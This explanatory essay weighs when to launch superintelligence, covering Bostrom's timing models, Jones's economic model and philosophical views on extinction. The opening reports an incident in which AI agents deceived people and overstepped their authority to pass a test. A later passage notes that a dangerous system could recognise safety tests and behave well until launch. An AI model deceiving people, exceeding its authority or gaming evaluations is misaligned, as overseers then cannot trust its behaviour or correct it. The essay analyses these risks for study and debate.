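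The agents were trying to pass a test, and none of this shows that they wanted to hurt people or hold on to power. A June report by METR (2026) found that AI agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. Hacking a company is also very different from surviving without human help, and even more different from killing everyone.

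Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* emphasizes how OpenAI managed its systems. On this reading, better precautions could have prevented the attack. That is somewhat reassuring about today's agents, but less so about superintelligence, because the companies that launch it may also make mistakes.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days and concentrated on one week of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they noted every important removal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which Cotra expects would begin inside an AI company. Cotra was giving a personal impression of how the agents behaved, not estimating the probability of extinction.

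The more surprising the incident would be if AI were not dangerous, the more it should change an estimate. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 5% chance that AI trained by today's methods will try to seize power once it can, and a worried researcher thinks there is a 60% chance. Suppose both also think such an incident is three times as likely if AI will do this as if it won't. The skeptic should then move to about 14% and the researcher to about 82%. Their estimates would differ by 68 percentage points instead of 55, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

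## How the best timing depends on the risk, for people now alive

The best date to launch superintelligence may vary greatly with the launch risk, even when all other assumptions stay the same. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates how much it varies, counting only people alive today. He first compares launching now with never launching, then lets the date vary and adds complications one at a time. He offers the exact numbers mostly as illustrations and advises readers not to fixate on them. Some change a great deal when the assumptions change.

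### Now or never

In the yes-or-no version, people with 40 years left gain life expectancy from a launch if the risk is below 97.1%, or below 33.3% if success would bring only 60 years instead of 1,400. Both limits come from the same formula:

Limit = 1 − (years without superintelligence ÷ years after a successful launch)

Better lives would also raise the limits, to 98.6% and 66.7% if each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now.

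One commenter on the paper objected to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the launch risk stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would score the same as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the first launch horrible. Bostrom replied that the model measures only the effect on life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that an average leaves out the huge inequality between the survivors and the dead. The reply is fair, but it means the 97% limit does not by itself justify launching at a risk of, say, 90%.

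### When to launch

The next version lets humanity wait while safety work lowers the risk. It needs four quantities:

- *m0* is background mortality before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5% a year.
- *m1* is mortality after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07% a year.
- *p* is the launch risk at a given moment.
- *k* is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers that risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105.

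Consider a person alive just before a possible launch who is deciding whether to delay it briefly. Each year of delay makes the launch safer, which is worth *k* × *p* × 1,400 years of life, and gives the person a year of ordinary life. But they may die before the launch and miss its benefits, an expected loss of *m0* × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years for each year of delay. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the benefits are about 30.5 years of life per year of delay and the loss is 28, so a short delay is worthwhile.

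As the risk falls, there is less of it left to remove, and a launch becomes more valuable to those who live to see it. The best time to launch is when the benefits and the loss are equal. Dividing everything by 1,400 gives:

*k* × *p* + *m1* = *m0* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m0* − *m1*) ÷ (*k* + *m0*)

With progress of 10% a year, this threshold is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or 18.6%. A 20% risk takes 8.1 months to fall that far, which matches the wait in Bostrom's table. A 50% risk takes 9.4 years.

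The starting risk therefore affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept. Whether the risk starts at 50% or 20%, they should launch when it falls to 18.6%. Anyone who thinks it is already lower should launch immediately.

In the model, waiting helps much more at some levels of initial risk than at others. If the initial risk of extinction is 20%, waiting the ideal 8.1 months adds less than one year to the average of 1,120 years of life that people would get from launching immediately. Waiting five years instead would reduce the average by about 26 years, or 2%, but would cut the risk of extinction to about 12%. Anyone who cared even slightly about something besides their own life expectancy could reasonably choose the longer wait. If the initial risk is 50%, waiting 9.4 years raises the average from 700 years to about 910, so launching immediately would be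 a serious mistake.

### Why very slow and very fast progress both favor an early launch

If only the rate of progress in safety research changes, the same rule gives the longest waits when progress is fairly slow, not when it is fastest.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None |
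| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, a year's delay lowers it by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die waiting, so people now alive might as well launch immediately. If the risk falls by 90% a year, they should wait for a much safer launch, but the wait is short. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by around 8% a year.

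Waits become very long only when the risk is high and progress is slow. At a 95% risk and progress of 1% a year, the rule gives a wait of 31.4 years. The paper's table misprints this entry, as a reader discovered by recalculating it. With no progress, the threshold is 97.1%, as in the yes-or-no version, because waiting then achieves nothing.

Two people can therefore oppose a delay for opposite reasons. One may think that safety research is hopeless without a finished system to study, and the other that it will solve the problem within months. If both put the initial risk at 50% and want a launch within a year, the first would launch with the risk still at about 50%, and the second after it had fallen to about 0.5%.

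### Impatience, better lives and caution

The basic model treats a year of life in the distant future the same as a year of life now. Bostrom next applies a discount rate of 3% a year, so later years count for less. He then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and finally adds risk aversion. The table shows how these changes affect two cases, both with progress of 10% a year. The limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

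| Version | Limit for launching now instead of never | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97.1% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44.2% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Later life also twice as good | 72.1% | None | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion also added | 61.1% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on whether to launch at all. It shrinks the 1,400 years of life after a launch to the equivalent of 32.6, because most of them are centuries away, and the 40 years without one to 18.2. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as not launching, so a 50% risk is no longer worth taking if safety work is making no progress. The 97% figure assumes that people value a year of life centuries from now as much as next year.

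Whether discounting favors waiting depends on how good life is after the launch. If it is longer but no better than life now, a higher discount rate lengthens the best wait. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is 10.4 years at a rate of 1.5%, 11.3 at 3% and 12.5 at 5%. If later life is twice as good, the best wait shortens as the rate rises, from 7.7 years to 6.7 and then 5.7. Impatient people care less about living for centuries, which favors waiting, but they also dislike postponing a better life, which favors launching sooner.

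Further improving life after the launch has a limited effect on the best timing. Even if that life were infinitely good, people who faced a 50% risk should wait about 3.6 years at a 3% discount rate, since they could enjoy it only if the launch succeeded. The best timing would then be the one that maximizes the chance of a successful launch within their lifetimes, with some penalty for delay.

Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss for the chance to double the years they have left. Bostrom represents this risk aversion with a curve from health economics, on which doubling a life makes it 67% more valuable instead of 100%. A person with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but, without discounting, would accept a 93% risk of immediate death for a chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40. It is hard to believe that most people would do so. The curve may describe choices about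 a few decades reasonably well but be a poor guide to choices about a millennium, and Bostrom's conclusion that even substantial risk aversion does not change the overall picture depends on extending it that far.

### A pause after the system exists

In the model so far, safety improves at a steady rate and humanity could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom expects safety researchers to make much faster progress once they can study the finished system and use it to help with their research. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would later slow.

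His phased model divides the time after AI becomes ready to launch into stages. These are the figures for one scenario in which it is ready immediately with a 20% launch risk:

| Stage after the system is ready | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Fourth | Unlimited | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

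If we include the discounting, better life and risk aversion described earlier, the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the first two stages. A starting risk of 5% shortens it to 3.6 months, and one of 80% lengthens it to 6.3 years. These three lengths recur in Bostrom's results because they are the points at which progress slows and further waiting often stops being worthwhile. They depend on stage lengths that he assumed, so the broader finding, that people should pause while progress is fast and launch when it slows, is more reliable than the 1.3-year figure.

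In another scenario, the system is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year in the meantime. An initial risk of 50% falls to 29.5% by the time the system is ready, and a 1.3-year pause then lowers it to about 15%. If people could also speed up development, the best plan in the model would be to build the system at once and then hold it back for about four years. They would launch 11 months earlier than with normal development and no pause, and at a risk of about 20% instead of 29.5%. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause.

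Following only the advice to rush is riskier than following only the advice to pause before launch. If people rushed to build the system and then failed to pause, they would launch at a 50% risk, compared with 29.5% if they had done nothing unusual. The calculation also assumes that rushing skips some safety work but does not otherwise make the system more dangerous. People who doubt that companies in a race would pause for four years with a finished system have reason to be wary of the advice to rush.

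Bostrom adds a reason to keep the pause short. AI that was almost ready to launch might already be dangerous in other ways, such as by helping people make biological weapons or by provoking a war. If these dangers doubled background mortality during the pause, the best pause starting from a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

### Launching when the tests go well

A fixed pause doesn't change in response to what researchers learn during it. In Bostrom's last model, researchers begin without knowing the risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. After each test, they revise their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

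In the fastest stage, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has dropped from 50% to 40%. Passing lowers the estimated risk to about 24%, and failing raises it to about 64%. One test is quite informative, although it cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

If the system is ready now and the third stage brings progress of 5% a year, the best policy with tests has people launch after an average of 1.4 years when the original risk was 1%, and 8.9 years when it was 99%. Without tests, they would launch after 3.9 years in every case. The tests lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with better third-stage progress, tests bring the average launch forward by about two years and slightly raise the risk, because people no longer have to delay systems that pass to guard against those that might fail.

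The gain in expected value is under 4% in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. He thinks that better or more frequent tests would help more, and that real tests could also show researchers what to fix. But his model optimistically assumes that a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to its danger. A system that recognized the tests and behaved well until the launch would pass them all, and each pass would wrongly make researchers more confident. Bostrom also points out that tests are useless if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

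### Jones and the value of getting richer

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighs the same danger mainly against economic growth. A Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023) summary of a talk by Jones describes the simplest version. An imaginary social planner, who wants the best result for society, chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use makes people richer but carries some risk of extinction. The planner maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being people get from consumption.

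Bostrom counts the future life-years of people now alive, whereas Jones's utilitarian planner counts the welfare of society. Bostrom groups Jones's paper with earlier work that mostly took the impersonal view. But in the simplest version of Jones's model, time does not pass and no new generations are born, so someone who cares only about people now alive can use it too.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility. Jones finds that with logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, large gains in consumption can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or more, the model justifies only a very small risk.

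For example, suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. With logarithmic utility, the planner uses AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by about 55 and has a 33% chance of killing everyone. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk is about 4%.

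With the higher coefficient, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better, because people soon run out of things worth buying. Someone with those preferences should accept at most about a 14% risk of death for it. But doubling the length of life doubles its value even for someone who already has all the possessions they want, so the limit might then be a 50% risk. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more.

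Bostrom's limits are so high because almost all the benefit in his basic model is extra life, the one benefit that can make even Jones's cautious planner accept a large risk. For people who expect superintelligence to make them rich but not to extend their lives much, Jones's 4% is more relevant than Bostrom's 97%.

Jones's planner also cannot make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in an essay also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, which had returned a pause that was better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in some cases. This error is a good reason to check such results by hand where possible, as the simple rule for Bostrom's model allows.

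### How quickly people die

Bostrom's assumption of a constant background death rate of 2.5% a year may be the most important weakness in the basic model. It correctly gives people an average of 40 more years of life, but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population each year. In the model, 22% of people now alive die within ten years, but the true figure is closer to 8%. Most deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old.

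The case against a short delay depends on how many people would die during it. Reducing the annual death rate in the rule from 2.5% to 0.75% lowers the threshold from 18.6% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from 8.1 months to more than 11 years. These figures slightly overstate the change, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. But even at 1% a year, the threshold is about 8% and the wait is 8.6 years.

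The correction matters less if people discount the future and expect a better life after the launch, because both give them other reasons to hurry. With 3% discounting and a life twice as good, a background mortality of 1% lengthens the wait from nothing to 1.6 years at a 20% risk, and from 6.7 to 10.3 years at a 50% risk. The pauses in the phased model are probably too short for the same reason. The correction weakens the claim that the best delays are usually brief, but it doesn't change the 97% limit, which depends only on average lifespans.

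### Whether 1,400 years is the right prize

Readers also questioned the 1,400 years, which Bostrom agreed he had picked "somewhat arbitrarily". Raising the figure to a million years has little effect, although one reader argued that it would make the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. With progress of 10% a year, the threshold rises from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the wait when the risk starts at 50% falls from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once the gain from a successful launch is very large, increasing it further raises the value of launching safely as much as the value of launching soon.

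Assuming a smaller benefit from success has a much greater effect. If success brought only 60 years of life, people should wait almost 11 years at a 20% risk and almost 20 years at a 50% risk. The best timing therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence would extend life by centuries or by a couple of decades, and nobody has evidence that could settle this.

Another commenter doubted that everyone would get the treatments. If only one person in ten did, and the rest still had 40 years, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years and the yes-or-no limit would fall to 77%. If only one in a hundred did, the limit would be about 25%. Even these limits are misleading because they are based on averages. People who missed out would have risked their lives without gaining any years, so a launch at any risk would be a bad bet for anyone who knew in advance that they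 would miss out.

The model also treats death as the worst result. Several commenters thought a failed launch might leave people alive in permanent servitude or misery. If one failure in ten made people's lives as bad as a success would make them good, the threshold would drop from 18.6% to 16.9%, and the best wait when the risk starts at 20% would grow from 8.1 months to 1.6 years. Such outcomes would have to be fairly common, or extremely bad, to change the answer much more than that.

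### Longer lives without superintelligence

If medicine could slow aging without superintelligence, people would have more time to wait for a safer launch. In the basic model, halving background mortality lengthens the best wait to 6.6 years if the risk starts at 20%, and to 15.3 years if it starts at 50%. Bostrom adds that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of them would live to see it.

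One reader complained that the paper models many rates of safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. The complaint is reasonable because the breakthrough could change the best date by decades. Bostrom replied that longevity research has progressed slowly so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause late, when the available AI would be most useful to medicine.

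If brain preservation worked, it would have a similar effect to lower mortality. If half of those who died during the wait had arranged it, about half as many lives would be lost to delay. Bostrom thinks there is at least a somewhat decent chance that current methods are good enough, though hardly anyone uses them.

### If nobody knows the numbers

Most of Bostrom's models assume that people know the launch risk and how fast it is falling. Not knowing the risk matters less than it seems if they must choose a fixed date in advance. In the basic model, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90% should choose the same date as someone who is sure it is 50%.

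Uncertainty about safety progress is more serious, because the best date is very sensitive to it. Suppose the launch risk is 50%, and progress is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year. If people launch now and the rate would have been 10%, they lose about 210 years of life expectancy compared with the best choice. If they wait 9.4 years and the rate turns out to be 1%, they lose about 88 years. Waiting is better on average. They could do better than either by waiting a year or two to see how fast the research is progressing, then launching if it is slow.

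### If nobody is in charge

The models also assume that one decision-maker sets the date for everyone. Individuals applying the rule to themselves would choose very different dates. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with a constant 5% yearly chance of dying should want to launch once the risk has fallen to about 32%, while someone with a 1% chance should want to wait until it has fallen to 8%. Starting from a 50% risk, the first would wait about four years and the second about 17.

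Bostrom worries that this could lead to endless postponement. The people who control the launch will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they may prefer to wait for decades. By then, other healthy people may have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that it could happen if a single country or an international body controlled the technology.

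A commenter suspected that the model itself has this flaw. If it gives a best wait of three years today, it might give another three years when people rerun it next year, and so on forever. That would happen only if safety work had achieved nothing in the meantime. When the risk is falling, each new calculation starts closer to the same threshold, so the wait gets shorter until it reaches zero.

Competition creates the opposite problem of a pause that may be too short. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its head start for safety work, because such a pause needs no new regulation and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the lead at a few months. That might be enough for the first stage of his phased model, which lasts 3.6 months and removes about 30% of the risk. It would not cover the second stage, so a leader that wanted to pause for the full 1.3 years would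 need its rivals to pause too.

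## How the answer changes when future generations count

For people now alive, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is 8.1 months if the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. In a similar model where the goal is humanity's long-term survival, the best wait is about 29 years. Which wait seems right depends largely on whether extinction is bad because billions of people would die or because nobody would live after them.

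### Three views of why extinction is bad

In 2025, the philosopher Émile Torres distinguished the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and grouped views on extinction by their position on the second.

Equivalence views hold that the only bad thing about human extinction is the dying. On these views, extinction would not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children and the last people died comfortably of old age. It would be terrible if a superintelligence killed everyone, because that would cut short more than eight billion lives. The victims might also suffer in a way that victims of smaller disasters do not, since they could not take comfort in the thought that life would go on. Torres broadly holds this view and wants to prevent extinction for these reasons.

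On further-loss views, losing the future is also bad. The loss might consist of happy lives, or of art, knowledge and unfinished projects such as a complete science of the universe. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought the end of humanity would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On a view like Sidgwick's, even a peaceful and voluntary extinction would be a disaster.

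Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, some because life contains so much suffering and others because humans do so much harm to other species. Most of them still oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, wants people to stop having children. Such a pro-extinctionist would object to launching a superintelligence that was likely to kill everyone, but would think the world better off once humanity was gone.

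All three views therefore imply that a reckless launch is wrong, but they differ on how much to sacrifice to prevent one. On an equivalence view, a death from cancer during a delay is about as bad as a death caused by AI, so the delay is justified only if it saves more lives than it loses. Someone who holds a further-loss view might accept many more deaths from cancer, because other people would live on after them.

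In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) criticizes Torres for claiming, without reviewing philosophers' work, that they lacked a robust framework for this question. A search for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework" found 259 results. Vilaça also complains that Torres imagines an all-powerful AI instead of giving evidence for one, and that Torres uses the word "eugenics" to discredit opponents. One of Torres's targets was a paper Vilaça co-wrote about creating artificial successors if extinction were already unavoidable.

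The complaint about the literature seems fair, although 259 search results don't show that anyone had answered the question. Vilaça accepts that the three views may be a useful introduction but finds the reasons for choosing them unclear. The choice can be defended, however, because each view corresponds to one possible answer about the value of humanity's survival. Leaving aside how people die, a world without people could be worse, better, or neither worse nor better than one in which humanity continues. But the classification doesn't show how much worse or better it would be, and the best launch date depends heavily on that.

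### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a way to find out how much the lost future matters to someone. His 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* compares three outcomes:

- Peace.
- A nuclear war that kills 99% of people.
- A nuclear war that kills 100% of people.

Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two, but he thought the opposite. With today's population, the first difference is about 8.2 billion deaths. The second is another 83 million deaths, plus the loss of everyone who would have descended from the survivors. If there would have been a trillion descendants, the second difference is more than 100 times as large as the first, measured in lives.

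This assumes that the survivors would probably recover. If they had only a 50% chance of rebuilding, the war that killed 99% would already cause half the expected loss of future lives. The first difference would then be slightly greater than the second, even for someone who counted every future life in full.

The comparison also affects how to read estimates of AI risk, many of which give the chance of a disaster that kills more than 10% of people. On an equivalence view, a disaster that killed 90% would be roughly nine-tenths as bad as extinction, so these estimates cover much of what matters. On Parfit's view, such a disaster might be only a tiny fraction as bad as extinction, as long as humanity recovered.

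### How other people judge the comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations. They did not say what kind of catastrophe occurred, and they lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater.

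In a British sample, 257 people saw this version and 213 gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213 (23%) thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater. In a US replication, the figure was 19%, so Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think.

Other participants saw a variation on the question. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking thought the second difference was greater.

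| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe sterilizes 80% or 100% of people | 47% | 29% |
| Standard version with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, excellent future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterilization versions were meant to weaken the focus on human victims, and more people then gave Parfit's answer, although the US sterilization result was not quite statistically significant. The effect of the reminder is harder to interpret, because telling participants that survivors could recover and have a long future may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. In the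 last version, the researchers told participants that the future would have no war, crime or sadness. The responses show that most people care about an excellent future if they can be sure of it, but nobody who decides whether to launch superintelligence can be sure of that.

The change from 99% to 80% probably made Parfit's answer easier to give. In the new version, the second difference is greater if the lost future is worse than the deaths of 60% of the world's population, compared with 98% in Parfit's version.

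Of 28 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause, 24 gave Parfit's answer to the standard question. Among Oxford students the share was 37%, lower than in that group but higher than among the public. People who want to prevent extinction may therefore disagree with the public about a long delay even when both accept the same estimate of the risk.

The US and Oxford studies came from the same researchers as the original. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked related questions in the US and China but did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In three samples, 66–70% of participants said that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 7–9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if it were painless, which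 fits a further-loss view better than a concern only about suffering.

However, Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight goals, below reducing homelessness and above improving transportation. In another US sample, the median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's top priority. Coleman and colleagues also taught some participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, but this did not change their priorities.

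### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's early work gave far more weight to the future than most of these participants did. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly ten trillion stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If computers ran simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

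Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to call for the fastest possible progress. A delay loses a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. By contrast, in Bostrom's 2026 model, people now alive who face a 20% launch risk should accept only about six months of delay for the same reduction.

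Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but *Astronomical waste*, an online reference entry, notes that writers now usually mean the loss from never settling space.

The 2003 paper also anticipated the case for speed. On a person-affecting view, people alive today have to survive long enough to benefit from humanity's expansion into space. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of their doing so below about 1%. Even a 1% chance might be worth a great deal if the survivors could live for billions of years, so someone with this view would have to balance speed against safety. The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they count different people.

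The argument for safety doesn't require strict utilitarianism. It holds on many views that add up the good in different people's lives, including friendship and beauty as well as pleasure, and that don't count later lives for less. Bostrom thinks it can still hold if the future is discounted somewhat, but a steady rate of 3% a year would be too high, because a life 500 years from now would then count for less than a millionth of a life today.

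### The best launch date when survival is the goal

A delay of 10 million years also makes sense only if humanity can survive it. An asteroid, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might kill everyone in the meantime, so even people who care only about the long-term future have a reason not to wait forever.

Bostrom's timing rule is easy to adapt to this longer view. The calculations that follow are an illustration, not his results. They replace background mortality with *h*, the background extinction risk, and assume that a successful launch would remove this risk completely. The aim is to maximize:

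Chance of long-term survival = chance of surviving the wait × chance of a successful launch

The reasoning is the same as for living people. A year of delay gains about *k* × *p* in safety and loses *h* × (1 − *p*), because humanity may die out first. It is best to launch when the two are equal, which happens when the launch risk falls to:

*p* = *h* ÷ (*k* + *h*)

If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, the threshold is 0.001 ÷ 0.1064, or 0.94%. A launch risk of 20% takes about 29 years to fall that far. If humanity waits that long to launch, its chance of long-term survival is about 96%, compared with 80% if it launches immediately and 81% if it waits 8.1 months.

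This would greatly harm people alive today. In Bostrom's basic model, about half of them would die during the 29 years, and their average life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 690. Even with more realistic death rates, well over a billion people would die.

Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that expresses the same rule differently. Humanity should wait as long as the annual percentage growth in its chance of a successful launch exceeds the annual background extinction risk. At a 20% launch risk, the chance of success is 80% and is growing by about 2.6% a year, far more than the 0.1% background risk, so waiting is worthwhile. When the launch risk has fallen to 0.94%, the chance of success is growing by only 0.1% a year, so humanity should launch.

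The best wait depends strongly on the background risk. The table keeps safety progress at 10% a year.

| Yearly background extinction risk | Launch once the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.94% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 14 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 7.9 years | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 19.2% | 4.8 months | 9.1 years |

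The 0.1% figure may be too high. Estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament imply an extinction risk of about 0.08% a year according to experts and 0.013% according to superforecasters. Both figures include extinction caused by AI, so the risk from everything else should be lower. The background risk would have to be about 2.4% a year for the survival rule to yield a wait of only 8.1 months. At that rate, humanity would have less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting another century without superintelligence.

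A single country might accept more risk. If its leaders thought war had a 1% chance of destroying their country each year, and cared only about its survival, they would be willing to launch superintelligence at a risk of 8.7%, about nine times the risk that humanity as a whole should accept when its background risk is 0.1%.

Slower safety progress widens the contrast with Bostrom's model. If safety work cuts a 20% launch risk by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best for people now alive, but someone who cares only about survival should wait about 79 years. If progress instead slows as in Bostrom's phased model, the risk falls quickly for about the first 15 months and by only 2% a year in the long run. The best pause under the survival rule is then about 33 years, compared with the 1.3 years that Bostrom finds best for people now alive.

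However, if safety work has stopped for good, the rule is to launch at any extinction risk below 100%, because waiting would only give something else time to kill everyone. A permanent ban has the same drawback in this model, so concern for future generations is a stronger reason for a long delay than for never building superintelligence. But other technologies might make humanity safe without superintelligence, and then this objection to a permanent ban would no longer apply.

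People who care about the long-term future also have to count bad outcomes other than extinction. In the earlier example, a launch had a 15% chance of killing everyone but a 30% chance of putting AI permanently in control. If a takeover would ruin the future even when people survived, the relevant risk is 30%, and the best wait rises from 26 years to 33. The wait would rise less if a civilization run by AI could be valuable.

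### Whether people who may never exist have claims

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that people who might never be born have no claim on us, which would make all of this irrelevant. The argument starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Only individuals can object, and only for reasons of their own. Someone who never exists bears no burden, so they have nothing to object to. On this view, killing everyone would still wrong the people killed, but failing to create future generations would not wrong those generations.

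Beard and Kaczmarek answer with an idea from Parfit's last paper. A person who never exists is not made worse off, because there is no such person. But if they had existed and been happy, their life would have been good for them. Parfit thought an outcome can be worse in one way because it benefits people less, even if it leaves nobody worse off. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that contractualists could accept this and let people object to losing a benefit as well as to bearing a burden.

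Beard and Kaczmarek's most persuasive example is a child whose life would contain nothing but pain. Nearly everyone agrees that this suffering is a reason not to have the child. If a possible person's misery counts against creating them, it seems odd that their happiness should not count in favor. A defender of Finneron-Burns can reply that the suffering child would exist and could complain, whereas if a happy person is never created, nobody exists to miss the happiness. This reply is consistent, and Beard and Kaczmarek admit that their arguments cannot force a contractualist to give it up.

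The philosopher Johann Frick also denies that extra happy lives are valuable in themselves. He defends the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. One argument for this, from the philosopher John Broome, is that when governments decide how much to spend on safer roads, they count the people who would be saved but not their descendants, who might eventually be far more numerous.

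Beard and Kaczmarek think governments leave out the descendants of people saved by safer roads because nobody knows how those descendants' lives would go. If the intuition of neutrality were the reason, governments would still have to count the few descendants whose lives would be terrible, since the intuition applies only to lives worth living. Safer roads might then look harmful, which is absurd. This is a good objection to the road-safety argument, but people could still hold the intuition for other reasons. Many couples who decide not to have children, for instance, do not feel they have deprived anyone.

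Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, suggests that humanity has value in itself and that the right response is to try to keep it going, even if its extinction would cause no suffering. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, distinguishes this wish to conserve something valuable from the aim of adding as many flourishing lives as possible. On Frick's view, the reason to prevent extinction does not necessarily become a thousand times stronger if a thousand times as many people could live. That reason could justify a delay of years or decades without justifying one of 10 million years. As *‘Humanity’* points out, Frick leaves open what would count as humanity surviving.

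Samuel Scheffler gives a reason for people alive today to care whether humanity survives. He argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, so someone who loves music or their community's traditions has a reason to regret extinction even if it happens after their death. Scheffler also thinks many people would lose interest in their own projects if they knew humanity was about to end. Living people have these concerns, so a person-affecting view can include them. Bostrom's models leave them out because they measure only how long people live and how good their lives are.

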